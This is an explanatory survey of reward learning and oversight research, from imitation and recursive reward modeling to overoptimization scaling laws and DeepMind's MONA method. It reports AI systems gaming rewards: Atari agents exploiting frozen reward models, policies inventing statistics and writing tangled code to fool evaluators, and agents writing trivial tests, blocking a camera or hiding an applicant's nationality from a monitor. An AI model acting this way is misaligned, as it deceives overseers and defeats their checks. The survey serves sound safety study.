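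Leike and colleagues list several practical difficulties with imitation. Only experts can provide good demonstrations, but people with less expertise can often give useful feedback. Experts' time is expensive, though it isn't clear which method needs more data. Demonstrations also leave out much of the thinking behind them. A mathematician may solve a problem by noticing a similarity to one in another field, and a model that sees only the finished proof has no direct way to learn to notice such similarities.

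Iterated amplification helps with this because the person writes out subquestions and uses the answers. However, it can only capture reasoning that people can put into words.

Mistakes can also compound when a policy acts over many steps. A model that learns to drive by imitating a careful driver sees very few examples of a car drifting off the road. A small steering mistake may put it in a position the driver never showed how to recover from, and it may then make a bigger mistake. With a 1% chance of a mistake at each step, a policy has about a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without one. Leike and colleagues suggest that a learned reward might generalize to new situations more easily than learned behavior. For instance, a reward for staying in the lane still applies when the car is in an unfamiliar position.

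An imitator typically outperforms its demonstrator only by working faster or more consistently, so Leike and colleagues doubt that plain imitation will be competitive in the long run. Iterated amplification can raise this limit, but the model still has to be able to imitate what the amplified overseer does.

Imitation is harder than it sounds when people and machines have different abilities. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Christiano imagines a robot that learns to stack blocks from a person. The person succeeds 95% of the time, taking about three seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot can also stack the blocks, but needs ten seconds. Stacking them slowly never exactly matches what the person does, while deliberately knocking them over every time matches in 5% of trials, so by this measure the robot imitates the person best by always failing.

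We want the robot to stack the blocks slowly, which the person never does. Developers would have to tell the robot that the result matters and the speed doesn't, which would mean scoring outcomes again. Christiano considered maximization a sensible response to this problem and the only one that researchers really understood. But he also thought imitation was worth trying to fix, because he wanted to avoid some of the problems with maximization.

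The same problem arises if amplification makes the overseer so capable that the model can't reproduce its answers. An answer that is close to the overseer's in most ways could be useless, like a proof with one wrong step. Dai suggested the overseer simplify its answers, as a teacher does for a child, and adjust the difficulty when the model stops learning. This might work well for explanations, but some problems may not have an answer simple enough for the model to learn.

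According to Arbital's *Imitation and justification*, imitation carries little risk that a system will satisfy its goal in a way nobody wanted, but imitating a person may be harder than solving the problem they are working on, as in Yudkowsky's Go example. Christiano suspected that unwanted solutions wouldn't be a serious difficulty for practical approval-directed systems either. The savings example suggests that whether he is right depends heavily on how good the overseer is and how hard the system searches.

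### What reinforcement learning adds

Hubinger notes that approval-based amplification should be more capable than imitative amplification if people are much better at recognizing good ideas than at producing them. The model may also learn more efficiently from ratings than from a simple measure of how closely it matches the overseer.

Recursive reward modeling can go further because the reward can cover a whole episode. The agent can learn that accepting a penalty in January leads to a better result in December, even if the overseer didn't realize this at the time. Hubinger expects this to encourage long-term strategies that maximizing each immediate rating would not. He also warns that both new ideas and long-term strategies could be dangerous. For example, an agent that can plan ahead could use that ability to run a company well, but also to hide the company's losses until after the annual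 review.

Hubinger points out that approval-based training can look much better than it is when bad ideas take a long time to fail. If an agent recommends a closed restaurant, the user will find out the same evening, but a fraudulent fund may pay out for years before it collapses.

A separate reward model could make some of these problems easier to find. Leike and colleagues argue that if people understand the reward, they know what the agent is trying to achieve, and they can test the reward model separately from the policy. For instance, they could show it known frauds and check whether it scores any of them highly. But a reward model that passes this test could still overrate a new kind of fraud.

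Developers can use different methods for different parts of a system. Saunders was most optimistic about combining imitation and reinforcement learning, and he used Atari games to illustrate how this could work. Suppose a system learns to evaluate moves in a game, and an agent then learns to choose the moves that the system rates highest. Choosing better moves doesn't obviously make the system better at evaluating them, so progress might stop there.

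Saunders's solution is to use reinforcement learning to answer some of the questions that go into an evaluation. The agent learns to choose moves with high ratings. The model that rates the moves learns by imitating an amplified overseer, who asks for the most useful information about each move's consequences. Another model learns by reinforcement learning to provide information that is rated as useful. As that model improves, the evaluations and the agent's moves improve too. This design limits where the system searches for high ratings, but the overseer still has to recognize when information that looks useful is misleading.

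## Experiments in which policies exploited the learned evaluator

The numbers in the fraudulent fund example were made up, but real policies have exploited their evaluators in much the same way, in Atari games, question answering and programming.

If a reward model approves the fund's forged accounts but the accountant whose judgments it learned from would not, the reward model is flawed, and training it on more of the accountant's judgments should correct it. If the accountant would approve them too, the human judgment is flawed, and even a perfect reward model would reproduce the error. Recursive reward modeling mainly addresses flawed human judgment. However, the most precise measurements are of flawed reward models, because researchers studying them can replace the human judge with a program whose judgments are correct by definition.

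Leike and colleagues also divide reward hacking into *reward gaming* and *reward tampering*. In reward gaming, the subject of the experiments below, the policy exploits a reward function that gives high scores to bad behavior. In reward tampering, it interferes with the process that produces the reward. For example, players of Super Mario World can run arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory program itself a higher score. Leike and colleagues found the existing examples of tampering somewhat contrived, and thought secure software might do more against it than an accurate reward model would. They were more worried about gaming, which they called "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling".

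### Atari agents and a frozen reward model

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play nine Atari games without showing them the score. Each agent began by imitating an expert's recorded games, then trained on a reward model that learned from comparisons of short clips, as in the 2017 experiments. In most runs, a program compared the clips by their true game score. These comparisons contained no human mistakes, so any way an agent found to cheat relied on a flaw in what the reward model had learned.

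The agent and the reward model normally trained together. After every 100,000 steps of play, the program compared new clips and the reward model trained on the results. A full run had 500 rounds and 6,800 comparisons, which covered less than 1% of what the agent did. This was enough for the agents to beat pure imitation of the expert in seven of the nine games.

The researchers then froze the finished reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Although the new agents had a trained reward model from the start, they did not do significantly better in any game, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the reward model's scores kept rising while the game scores collapsed. Ibarz and colleagues plot only one run for each, so the exact curves deserve little weight, but the drop is large.

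Part of the explanation is that a comparison of two clips contains little information. Each clip lasted about 1.7 seconds, and the reward model only learned which clip was better, not which moment earned the points. It therefore often gave its reward slightly too early or too late, which the agents could exploit in some games. Comparisons also don't show how much better one clip is. The result is the same whether a clip worth 10 points loses to one worth 11 or one worth 100.

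Feedback during training helps because it applies to the agent's current behavior. Suppose an agent discovers that walking back and forth in front of a door earns reward, and starts to spend 20% of its time doing this. If the system picks clips at random, about 36% of the new pairs will include at least one clip of this behavior. The program will prefer almost any clip with real progress, and the reward model will learn to give the walking a low score. If the reward model is frozen, this correction never happens. Ibarz and colleagues compare feedback during training to adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs designed to fool it. They found persistent reward hacking only when the feedback had stopped.

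Even with continuing feedback, game scores sometimes dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially if the comparisons contained mistakes. When people made the comparisons, new ones arrived only about every six hours, or roughly every 1.2 million steps of play. A temporary drop does no harm in a video game, but an agent managing real savings could lose them before the next round of feedback.

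### Mistakes that came from the people

Ibarz and colleagues also hired contractors to compare clips. Human feedback worked better than the program's only in Beamrider. The contractors got 5% to 10% of comparisons wrong, which had little effect in most games but did considerable damage in Montezuma's Revenge.

Other human errors were systematic. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so the agent could sometimes benefit from dropping the ball to get an easy hit when play restarted. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game doesn't subtract points for dying, and the agent became passive. They also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, presumably to encourage it, but the agent got stuck repeating the same fruitless behavior.

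The contractors for Montezuma's Revenge arguably had a different goal from the game's designers, but nobody wants a Pong player that misses the ball on purpose. The reward model had correctly learned that contractors liked to see the ball hit, so more comparisons of the same kind would not have helped much. Someone would have had to notice that the agent was losing points and tell the contractors to judge differently.

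### How much optimization a reward model can take

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a language model can be trained against a reward model before it starts to exploit it. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead, which they called the gold reward model, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of the comparisons to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

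They used two methods of optimization. In *best-of-n sampling*, the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The policy itself doesn't change. The other method was reinforcement learning, which does change the policy. In both cases, the gold score first rose and then fell, and simple formulas fit the curves well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

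R is the gain in gold score, and d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimized policy and the original one. For best-of-n, this divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The constants α and β depend on the proxy, and the researchers fitted them to the data. (This β is unrelated to the penalty in the savings example.) Roughly, α is how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β is how strongly further optimization pulls it down.

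For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). With made-up values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.15, the peak is at d = 2, where the gain is 2 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.6.

| Number of answers to choose from | Distance d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 1 | 0.45 |
| About 150 | 2 | 0.60 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 0.45 |
| About 24 million | 4 | 0 |

With these values, choosing from 22,000 answers is no better than choosing from six, and choosing from 24 million is no better than taking the first answer.

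Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it with up to 60,000. It predicted the new results well, which makes it more convincing than a formula fitted to those results afterwards.

The decline appears only in the average over many questions. For example, given the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest among ten answers. Among 100, its top answer was a confused sentence about a tornado, which it scored much higher than the sponge and the gold reward model scored much lower. Among 30,000, its top answer was about potholes, which the gold reward model scored even higher than the sponge.

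### Why the true score falls instead of leveling off

Random errors in a proxy can't explain the decline. Suppose a proxy's score is an answer's true quality plus random noise, and both follow bell curves of equal width. High scores will then reflect both quality and luck. On average, only half of any gain in the proxy's score will be real, but choosing answers with higher scores will still improve their average quality.

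Gao and colleagues think the decline happens mainly because optimization produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may learn to reward length itself. A policy can then lengthen its answers far past the point where more detail helps. The researchers had seen optimized policies give very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

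Gao and colleagues expected a more capable policy to exploit the proxy sooner, but a policy with 6 billion parameters reached its best gold score at almost the same distance from its starting point as one with 1.2 billion. The gap between the proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. This is mildly reassuring, but they tested only two sizes, and neither policy could deliberately manipulate the proxy. They warn that their formulas may not hold for policies that can.

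A penalty for drifting from the original policy didn't help much. It had the same effect as stopping the training early, and the gold score at any given distance from the original policy was no better than without the penalty. This result might depend on the training settings.

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. Some newer methods, called direct alignment algorithms, train a policy directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 to judge the results and found that the overoptimization formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods well. Correcting for answer length did not stop the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

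### What larger reward models and more comparisons achieve

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores fell more slowly. More comparisons also helped, but only beyond about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not change the gold score, while training on 8,000 different comparisons made it much better. However, Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of data.

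*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes such a rule. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This is because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and a policy that relies on them can do no better than pick the best of those answers. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of N answers is on average at most √(2 log N) standard deviations better than a typical one, or about 3.7 for 1,000 answers and 5.3 for a million.

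A limit on how far the policy may drift from the original restricts the gain as well. If σ is the standard deviation of quality and K is the largest divergence allowed, then

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Allowing more drift is therefore useless without more comparisons, and Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing K only in proportion to log(pM).

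The researchers tested the square-root-of-log rule using a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the rule explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, while growth in proportion to the number of comparisons explained only 57.1%. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so this proxy's results are not enough to determine which of the two is right. For the larger proxies, the tests favored the square root.

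Either way, additional comparisons soon add very little. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), a developer would need a trillion comparisons to double the gain from 1,000.

Aouad and colleagues also added noise to the gold reward model's choices, which changed about a third of the comparisons, and the trend persisted. This suggests that reward models can tolerate many random mistakes. The experiment did not test mistakes that all evaluators share, because the average choice still followed the gold score. The researchers also selected or reweighted answers from an existing model instead of training a policy by reinforcement learning, and they list policy training and human preferences as future work.

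### Policies that learned to convince people

Gao and colleagues note that their experiments leave out errors in human judgment. Wen and colleagues measured those errors directly, by separately recording whether an answer was correct, whether a person approved it, and what reward it earned in training. Training raised people's approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly changed correctness.

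For question answering, they trained a model with 7 billion parameters to choose between two answers to a question about a long text and argue for its choice. They ran this training once with a reward model trained on people's judgments of such arguments, and once with a general reward model trained on votes from a public chatbot website. For programming, they didn't have enough human judgments to train a reward model. They had noticed that evaluators usually tested a program on two or three simple inputs, so they rewarded the model for writing programs that passed the two easiest tests.

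They then hired 35 people to judge the answers and ten students to judge the programs, without telling them which outputs came from the trained model.

| Training reward | Wrong outputs approved, before and after training | Judgments that were mistaken, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model for this kind of question | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| General chatbot reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
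| Two easy tests for programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

These results are more worrying than those from the frozen Atari reward models. Anyone who watched the Atari agents could see that they were playing badly, but here the human evaluators approved more of the wrong outputs. The policies must therefore have exploited more than quirks of the reward models.

The policies learned several ways to be convincing. In question answering, they invented statistics, quoted the text selectively, and no longer contradicted themselves partway through an argument. In programming, they wrote tangled code, so the students relied more on their own tests. One faulty program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clear layout made the mistake easy to find.

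Wen and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, averaging 558 seconds instead of 540, so they weren't being lazier. The effect wasn't due to a few gullible people either, because between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the task, made more mistakes after the model's training. Most importantly, when the researchers rewarded models for being correct, the models got better at the tasks, and their remaining mistakes fooled people far less often. The flawed reward therefore seems to have caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

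The evaluators worked under time limits, and the models were small by the standards of 2026. But rushed training data can't fully explain the results, because the people whose judgments trained the first reward model had no time limit. The programming result is weaker evidence about reward modeling because the policy exploited two tests rather than a learned reward.

### Two attempts at a defense

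One possible defense is to look for signs of deception inside the model with a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a neural network's internal activity. In earlier work at Anthropic, a probe almost perfectly detected when a model was writing faulty code, but researchers had deliberately trained that model to write such code whenever a certain trigger appeared. Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their programming model, and it did little better than guessing. Developers therefore can't assume that a method that catches planted deception will also catch a policy that has learned by itself what people approve of.

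Lang and Forré suggest taking the evaluator's beliefs into account. If developers know that an evaluator in the robot hand experiment believed the hand had grasped the object, they can treat the approval as evidence that the evaluator wants the hand to grasp the object, instead of rewarding the hand for blocking the camera's view.

This can work only if the person's beliefs vary enough. Suppose someone values a firm grasp at 3 points and smooth movement at 1, but always believes that a clip shows either both or neither. Their scores are then always 4 or 0, which would also fit someone with the opposite priorities. Lang and Forré work out when such ambiguities disappear, and propose using large pretrained models to represent people's beliefs. Their work is theoretical, so we don't know how well their proposal would work against a policy that is learning to mislead people.

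### When the exploited model is the assistant

In recursive reward modeling, the assistant is also trained to get people's approval, so an assistant A1 that reviews an agent A2's programs may learn to write convincing reviews instead of accurate ones.

Suppose the user approves 80% of correct programs and, with honest reviews, 30% of faulty ones. If each approval is worth one point, correct programs earn 0.5 points more on average. If misleading reviews raise the approval rate of faulty programs to 48%, the difference shrinks to 0.32 points. Correct programs would still earn more on average, but A2 doesn't have to write average faulty programs. If A1 defends one kind of mistake so well that the user approves 90% of the programs that contain it, those programs earn more than correct ones, and A2 will learn to make that mistake.

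A good assistant could have the opposite effect by pointing out that A2's programs pass only easy tests. The user would then reject them, and the reward model would learn to give them low scores. The same process fixed loopholes in the Atari games, but with an assistant it can also correct human mistakes. Gao and colleagues mention recursive reward modeling as a way to reduce the errors in human judgment that their experiments leave out.

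The Atari results also suggest that developers should keep training the assistant, A1. If A1 stays fixed while A2 trains for a long time, A2 can learn to exploit whatever A1 consistently misses, as the Atari agents did with a frozen reward model. New judgments from the user won't help if the user depends on A1 to notice the problem. This is a good reason to train the agents together, as Leike and colleagues suggested, or at least to update A1 whenever A2's work changes noticeably.

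Gao and colleagues calculated what happens if developers train a new reward model several times during reinforcement learning. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up, so the curve starts over with each new reward model. With α = 0.45 and β = 0.15, one long run to d = 8 raises the gold score by about 1.1, while four runs of length 2, each with a new reward model, raise it by about 2.8.

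But they did not test these assumptions. Also, the same gold reward model judges every round, whereas in recursive reward modeling the user's judgments can get worse from one round to the next.

None of these experiments used a trained policy to help evaluate the next one. The Atari agents went through 500 rounds of feedback, but the person or program comparing the clips never had an assistant. Wen and colleagues measured one round of training with unassisted evaluators. To find out whether the errors shrink or grow, researchers would have to repeat these measurements over several rounds, with each trained model helping to judge its successor on tasks with known answers.

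## MONA: reinforcement learning limited to one step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tests a way to keep agents from setting up exploits that earn them reward later, like the savings agent's hidden January losses. The method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), reinforces each step based only on that step's own reward and an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task.

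MONA targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high total reward through an unwanted strategy that needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. The method works even if the overseer doesn't recognize the strategy, as long as the overseer sees no reason to prefer the step that sets it up.

In MONA, an overseer judges each step much as an overseer judges each output in approval-based amplification, but the overseers in these experiments had no help from earlier versions of the agent. David Lindner, who worked on the method, said in an interview (Filan, 2025) that he places it on a spectrum between imitation and reinforcement learning on final outcomes.

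### What each step learns from

At step i of a task with T steps, the two methods train the agent to take the action that maximizes

ordinary reinforcement learning: r(i) + r(i+1) + … + r(T)

MONA: r(i) + approval(i)

Here r(i) is the reward for step i, and the later rewards are those the agent can expect after taking that step. The term approval(i) is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task.

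Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and developers can check the program only with those tests. An overseer scores the tests, and the program's score is the share of them it passes. The numbers below are made up.

| First step | Score for the tests | Score for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Trivial tests | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

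Ordinary reinforcement learning compares the totals, so the agent learns to write trivial tests. MONA compares only 0.9 with 0.7, so the agent learns to write thorough ones. In the second step, it learns to pass as many of those tests as it can.

The overseer in this example doesn't know that trivial tests are a trick. It scores them slightly lower because they look less useful, and that is enough for MONA to train the agent away from them. If the overseer gave both kinds of test 0.9, MONA would favor neither, and the agent's choice would depend on its initial habits. If the overseer gave trivial tests 0.95, MONA would teach the agent to write them.

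### Agents that wrote their own tests

The first experiment used this setup with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. The agent wrote ten tests for a short Python problem, then the program. A fixed copy of the same model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct. The test score counted only a tenth as much as the program's, which gave the ordinary agent even more reason to accept a lower test score in exchange for a higher program score. Both agents were scored the same way, but the second step's reward helped train the first step only in the ordinary agent.

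Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act like a bad programmer, which left room for improvement. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, all ten tests used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the program returned its input unchanged, while the MONA agent's program sorted the list. A small penalty for long programs made returning the input slightly more rewarding than sorting it.

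Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times and plotted the scores without listing final values. On average, the ordinary agent earned more training reward, but the MONA agent's programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

Filan asked why the MONA agent didn't also write trivial tests, since these were correct too. Lindner replied that the grader probably scored thorough tests slightly higher, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The researchers hadn't tried rewarding correctness alone. Lindner argued, plausibly, that a person would also find ten identical tests odd. But then the result depends on the overseer at least slightly preferring the honest first step.

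### Agents that hid an applicant's nationality

In the second experiment, the agent reviewed made-up applications for a $5,000 loan. It first wrote a summary, which was supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected the applicant based only on that summary. A monitor penalized any reference to nationality.

The researchers built the data so that an agent could earn more reward by using nationality. Accepting Welsh applicants and rejecting English ones was always rewarded, whereas a rule based on whether income exceeded expenses gave the rewarded answer only 70% of the time. Each decision earned 1 point if it matched the rewarded answer and lost 1 point if it didn't. An agent that ignored nationality, as the researchers intended, could therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points per decision.

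The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the ordinary agent scored more. The monitor hardly penalized either agent, in the ordinary agent's case because it had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. One Welsh applicant earned just $355 a year more than she spent, and the agent wrote a summary praising her finances. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, the agent warned that she had very little disposable income.

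Across the whole dataset, swapping nationalities greatly reduced the ordinary agent's score but left the MONA agent's unchanged. The ordinary agent's two steps had also become coordinated, so that late in training it could get more out of its own summaries than an untrained copy of the model could.

The monitor seems to have contributed very little. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, but the ordinary agent still hid it in the tone of its summaries. MONA probably succeeded because the reward for the loan decision no longer affected how the agent wrote them.

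### Agents that blocked a camera

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, took place on a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole. It earned 1 point for each box it pushed in, with a small penalty for time, and the episode ended when a camera detected a box going in. But the agent could block the camera with one box, push in the other, and then push in the first.

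The researchers also kept an intended score, which the agent never received. It gave 1 point for the first box and subtracted 1 for the second. Ignoring the time penalty, cheating earns 2 points in training and 0 on the intended score, while pushing in a single box earns 1 point on both.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from data that Farquhar and colleagues released. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes and did the task as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9% of episodes.

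To test whether MONA works only by keeping the agent from discovering the trick, Farquhar and colleagues applied it to an agent that always cheated. The training removed the cheating in about as many steps as an agent needed to learn the task from scratch, so MONA also works on agents that already know the trick.

The researchers also let agents learn from rewards several steps ahead. Cheating became more common as this horizon grew. When blocking the camera took more boxes, cheating began only at longer horizons. Developers could use a longer horizon if they knew how many steps the shortest exploit takes, but they usually won't know this for a real task.

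Another experiment, in which two agents bid against each other in auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach the bidders to take turns winning at very low prices. The bidders tried several ways of coordinating, including hiding their price limits in their opening bids, but never settled on one, so there was no cheating for MONA to prevent.

### Who works out which steps matter

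Leike and colleagues warned in 2018 that myopic training reduces performance because the user, instead of the learning algorithm, has to solve the credit assignment problem. A user who can't do a backflip could still teach one, but would have to recognize which movements lead to it.

In the pension example, a MONA agent would learn to leave the expensive plan only if the overseer foresaw the benefit in January, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning could discover the benefit by trial and error.

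The overseer doesn't have to think of the best step, though. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval correctly estimates how well an expert would do from each new situation, a perfectly trained MONA agent earns at least as much reward as the expert, whereas a perfect imitator would only match the expert.

The experiments make the 2018 warning less worrying for tasks with a flawed reward. The MONA agents earned less training reward, as one would expect from the warning, but did better at what the researchers actually wanted. However, the reward they gave up came from cheating. None of the experiments included an honest long-term strategy that the overseer would have missed, and losing such strategies was the main concern of Leike and colleagues.

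Farquhar and colleagues accept that this loss of performance may be real. They say a MONA agent would find AlphaGo's Move 37 difficult or impossible to learn, because the move's value surprised human experts. Filan, who follows computer Go, was less sure, because AlphaGo's opponent Lee Sedol and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. He proposed training a Go program with MONA on a strong amateur's judgments and measuring how far it surpasses that amateur. This would test the warning much better, because Go has a correct score, so any loss of performance would be real.

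The first two experiments also required little credit assignment from the overseer, because each task had only two steps. Camera Dropbox allowed up to 50 steps, and the researchers calculated its approval from a policy that already did the task perfectly. Without any approval, the agent could do the task only by learning from rewards further ahead. This supports the warning that somebody has to do the credit assignment. Agents could still perform well when the approval was quite noisy, but they needed a longer horizon.

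Heath tried to replace this ideal overseer with a learned one. One small classifier estimated the chance that a step belonged to intended behavior, and another estimated the chance that it belonged to cheating. Heath used the first estimate minus the second as the approval. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that can barely do the task may not be able to cheat either. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and ran most versions only once. The second classifier also learned specifically to recognize cheating, which MONA is meant to make unnecessary.

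### How the approval can bring cheating back

MONA doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the programming experiment, agents sometimes wrote programs that listed the expected answer to each test. The penalty for long programs, not MONA, discouraged this. An agent can also earn approval by making a step look more useful than it is. The steps therefore have to be short, as in approval-based amplification. This limit could be very restrictive for a highly capable agent.

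The overseer must also base approval on predicted results, not observed ones. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model and used the reward for that copy's decision as the approval. The agent learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again. At the extreme, an overseer who waits for the final result and bases all approval on it has recreated ordinary reinforcement learning.

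Better predictions can cause the same problem. Suppose the overseer uses a prediction market to forecast how well each loan summary will score. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score without explaining why. The overseer would then approve the summary, and MONA would reinforce the cheating.

Filan pointed out that an overseer is unsafe only when it foresees the high reward but not the cheating behind it. For example, an overseer might correctly predict that a new corporate structure will be profitable without noticing that the profits depend on something shady. Lindner agreed that this could happen, especially with prediction markets, but thought it unlikely when people judge a plan by thinking it through themselves.

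Combining recursive reward modeling with MONA could make this situation more common, because the overseer would rely on assistants. An assistant that correctly predicts a plan will score well, but can't explain how, might be worse than no assistant.

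## Summarizing books with decomposition and reward models

Unlike the MONA experiments, an older OpenAI project gave its overseers help from earlier versions of the model. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarize whole books, mostly novels. The people who judged the longer summaries worked from shorter ones that the model had already written. Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, who had each co-written one of the 2018 proposals, managed the team.

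Books suit this kind of test because people can judge a summary of a book, but doing so is slow. The project's labelers, who wrote and judged summaries, needed over 12 hours on average to read a book. A labeler who has read the book can tell whether a summary is good, so the researchers could check how well their shortcut worked.

### From a play to 116 words

A fixed program first cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 450 words. The model summarizes each passage. The program then joins the summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the same model summarizes each group. This repeats until one summary is left.

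*OpenAI Summarizing Books*, an item in the Dynamically Typed newsletter, gives the word counts for *Romeo and Juliet* from OpenAI's demonstration. The last column is calculated by division.

| Step | Input | Output | Average input per summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The play: 25,433 words | 72 summaries: 5,809 words | 353 words |
| 2 | 72 summaries: 5,809 words | 7 summaries: 692 words | 830 words |
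| 3 | 7 summaries: 692 words | 1 summary: 116 words | 692 words |

To judge the final summary in this way, a labeler reads 692 words instead of the whole play. A typical book in the project was longer, with about 200 passages, 20 summaries at the second level, and two more levels above that. GPT-3 could only process 2,048 tokens at once, too few for a novel.

A passage from the middle of a book makes little sense alone, so the model also gets as many of its own summaries of the earlier text as fit in its input. For example, when it summarizes pages 5 and 6, it has the full text of those pages and summaries of pages 1 to 4.

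### Imitation first, then reinforcement learning

Labelers first wrote summaries, and the model learned to imitate them. Labelers then compared pairs of the model's summaries of the same text. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it to train the summarizer, with a penalty for drifting from the model trained by imitation. They repeated the comparisons and training many times. They asked labelers to judge summaries on coverage, accuracy and coherence, and to consider how well each summary used its length, so that longer summaries wouldn't automatically win.

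The researchers first trained the model to summarize passages from the beginning of each book. Once those summaries looked reasonable, they also trained it to combine the first 10 to 13 of them, and later moved on to the whole book. They used this order because people can't judge a combined summary when the summaries it draws on make no sense. More training on single passages also generally improved the ratings of the combined summaries one level up.

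The reward for each summary depended only on that summary, much as in approval-based amplification. This gave the model no incentive to slant a passage summary to make a later one look good, but also no incentive to keep a small detail that only becomes important 200 pages later, unless the labelers happened to value it.

Reinforcement learning also made the summaries less varied. At one point the model strongly favored summaries that began with someone who "reflects". The researchers therefore started each new round from their latest imitation-trained model instead of the previous reinforcement-learning model. This is a sensible precaution against the problem in the savings example, where modest drift in two rounds added up to a large drift.

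### Ratings from people who had read the book

For the main test, the researchers chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which weren't in GPT-3's training data. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. The labelers agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of two model summaries was better.

The best model had 175 billion parameters. Just over 5% of its summaries got a 6, and over 15% got a 5. According to OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), a 6 is similar to the average rating of human-written summaries. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than people's. Reinforcement learning clearly beat imitation at this size, but by a smaller margin in a model with 6 billion parameters.

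The benchmark results are harder to interpret than the ratings of the 2020 books, and are much weaker evidence. On BookSum, a collection of books with reference summaries, the best model scored 43.2 on a measure of shared words, compared with 39.5 for the best earlier system, but Wu and colleagues couldn't rule out that GPT-3 had seen some of this material before. On NarrativeQA, a second model had to answer questions about books and films using only the summaries. It scored 21.6, well below the 32.0 of the best earlier system, and OpenAI had to amend its original claim about this benchmark. GPT-3 did extremely well on the questions without any summaries, presumably from memory.

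### What an hour of labeling buys

Reinforcement learning may have done better in those ratings only because the imitation-trained models had learned from fewer labels. So the researchers ran a separate comparison with the smaller model, using only passages from the beginning of each book.

Writing a summary took a labeler about 6.5 minutes, including 2.5 minutes to read the passage. A comparison took only about 1.8 minutes, because labelers usually compared three summaries of the same passage and so read it once. Multiplying these times by the amount of data gives the hours below.

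| Training data | Labeler time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 written summaries | About 1,080 hours | |
| 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons | About 690 hours | About as good as 10,000 written summaries |
| 20,000 written summaries | About 2,170 hours | |
| 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons | About 1,380 hours | Significantly better than 20,000 written summaries |

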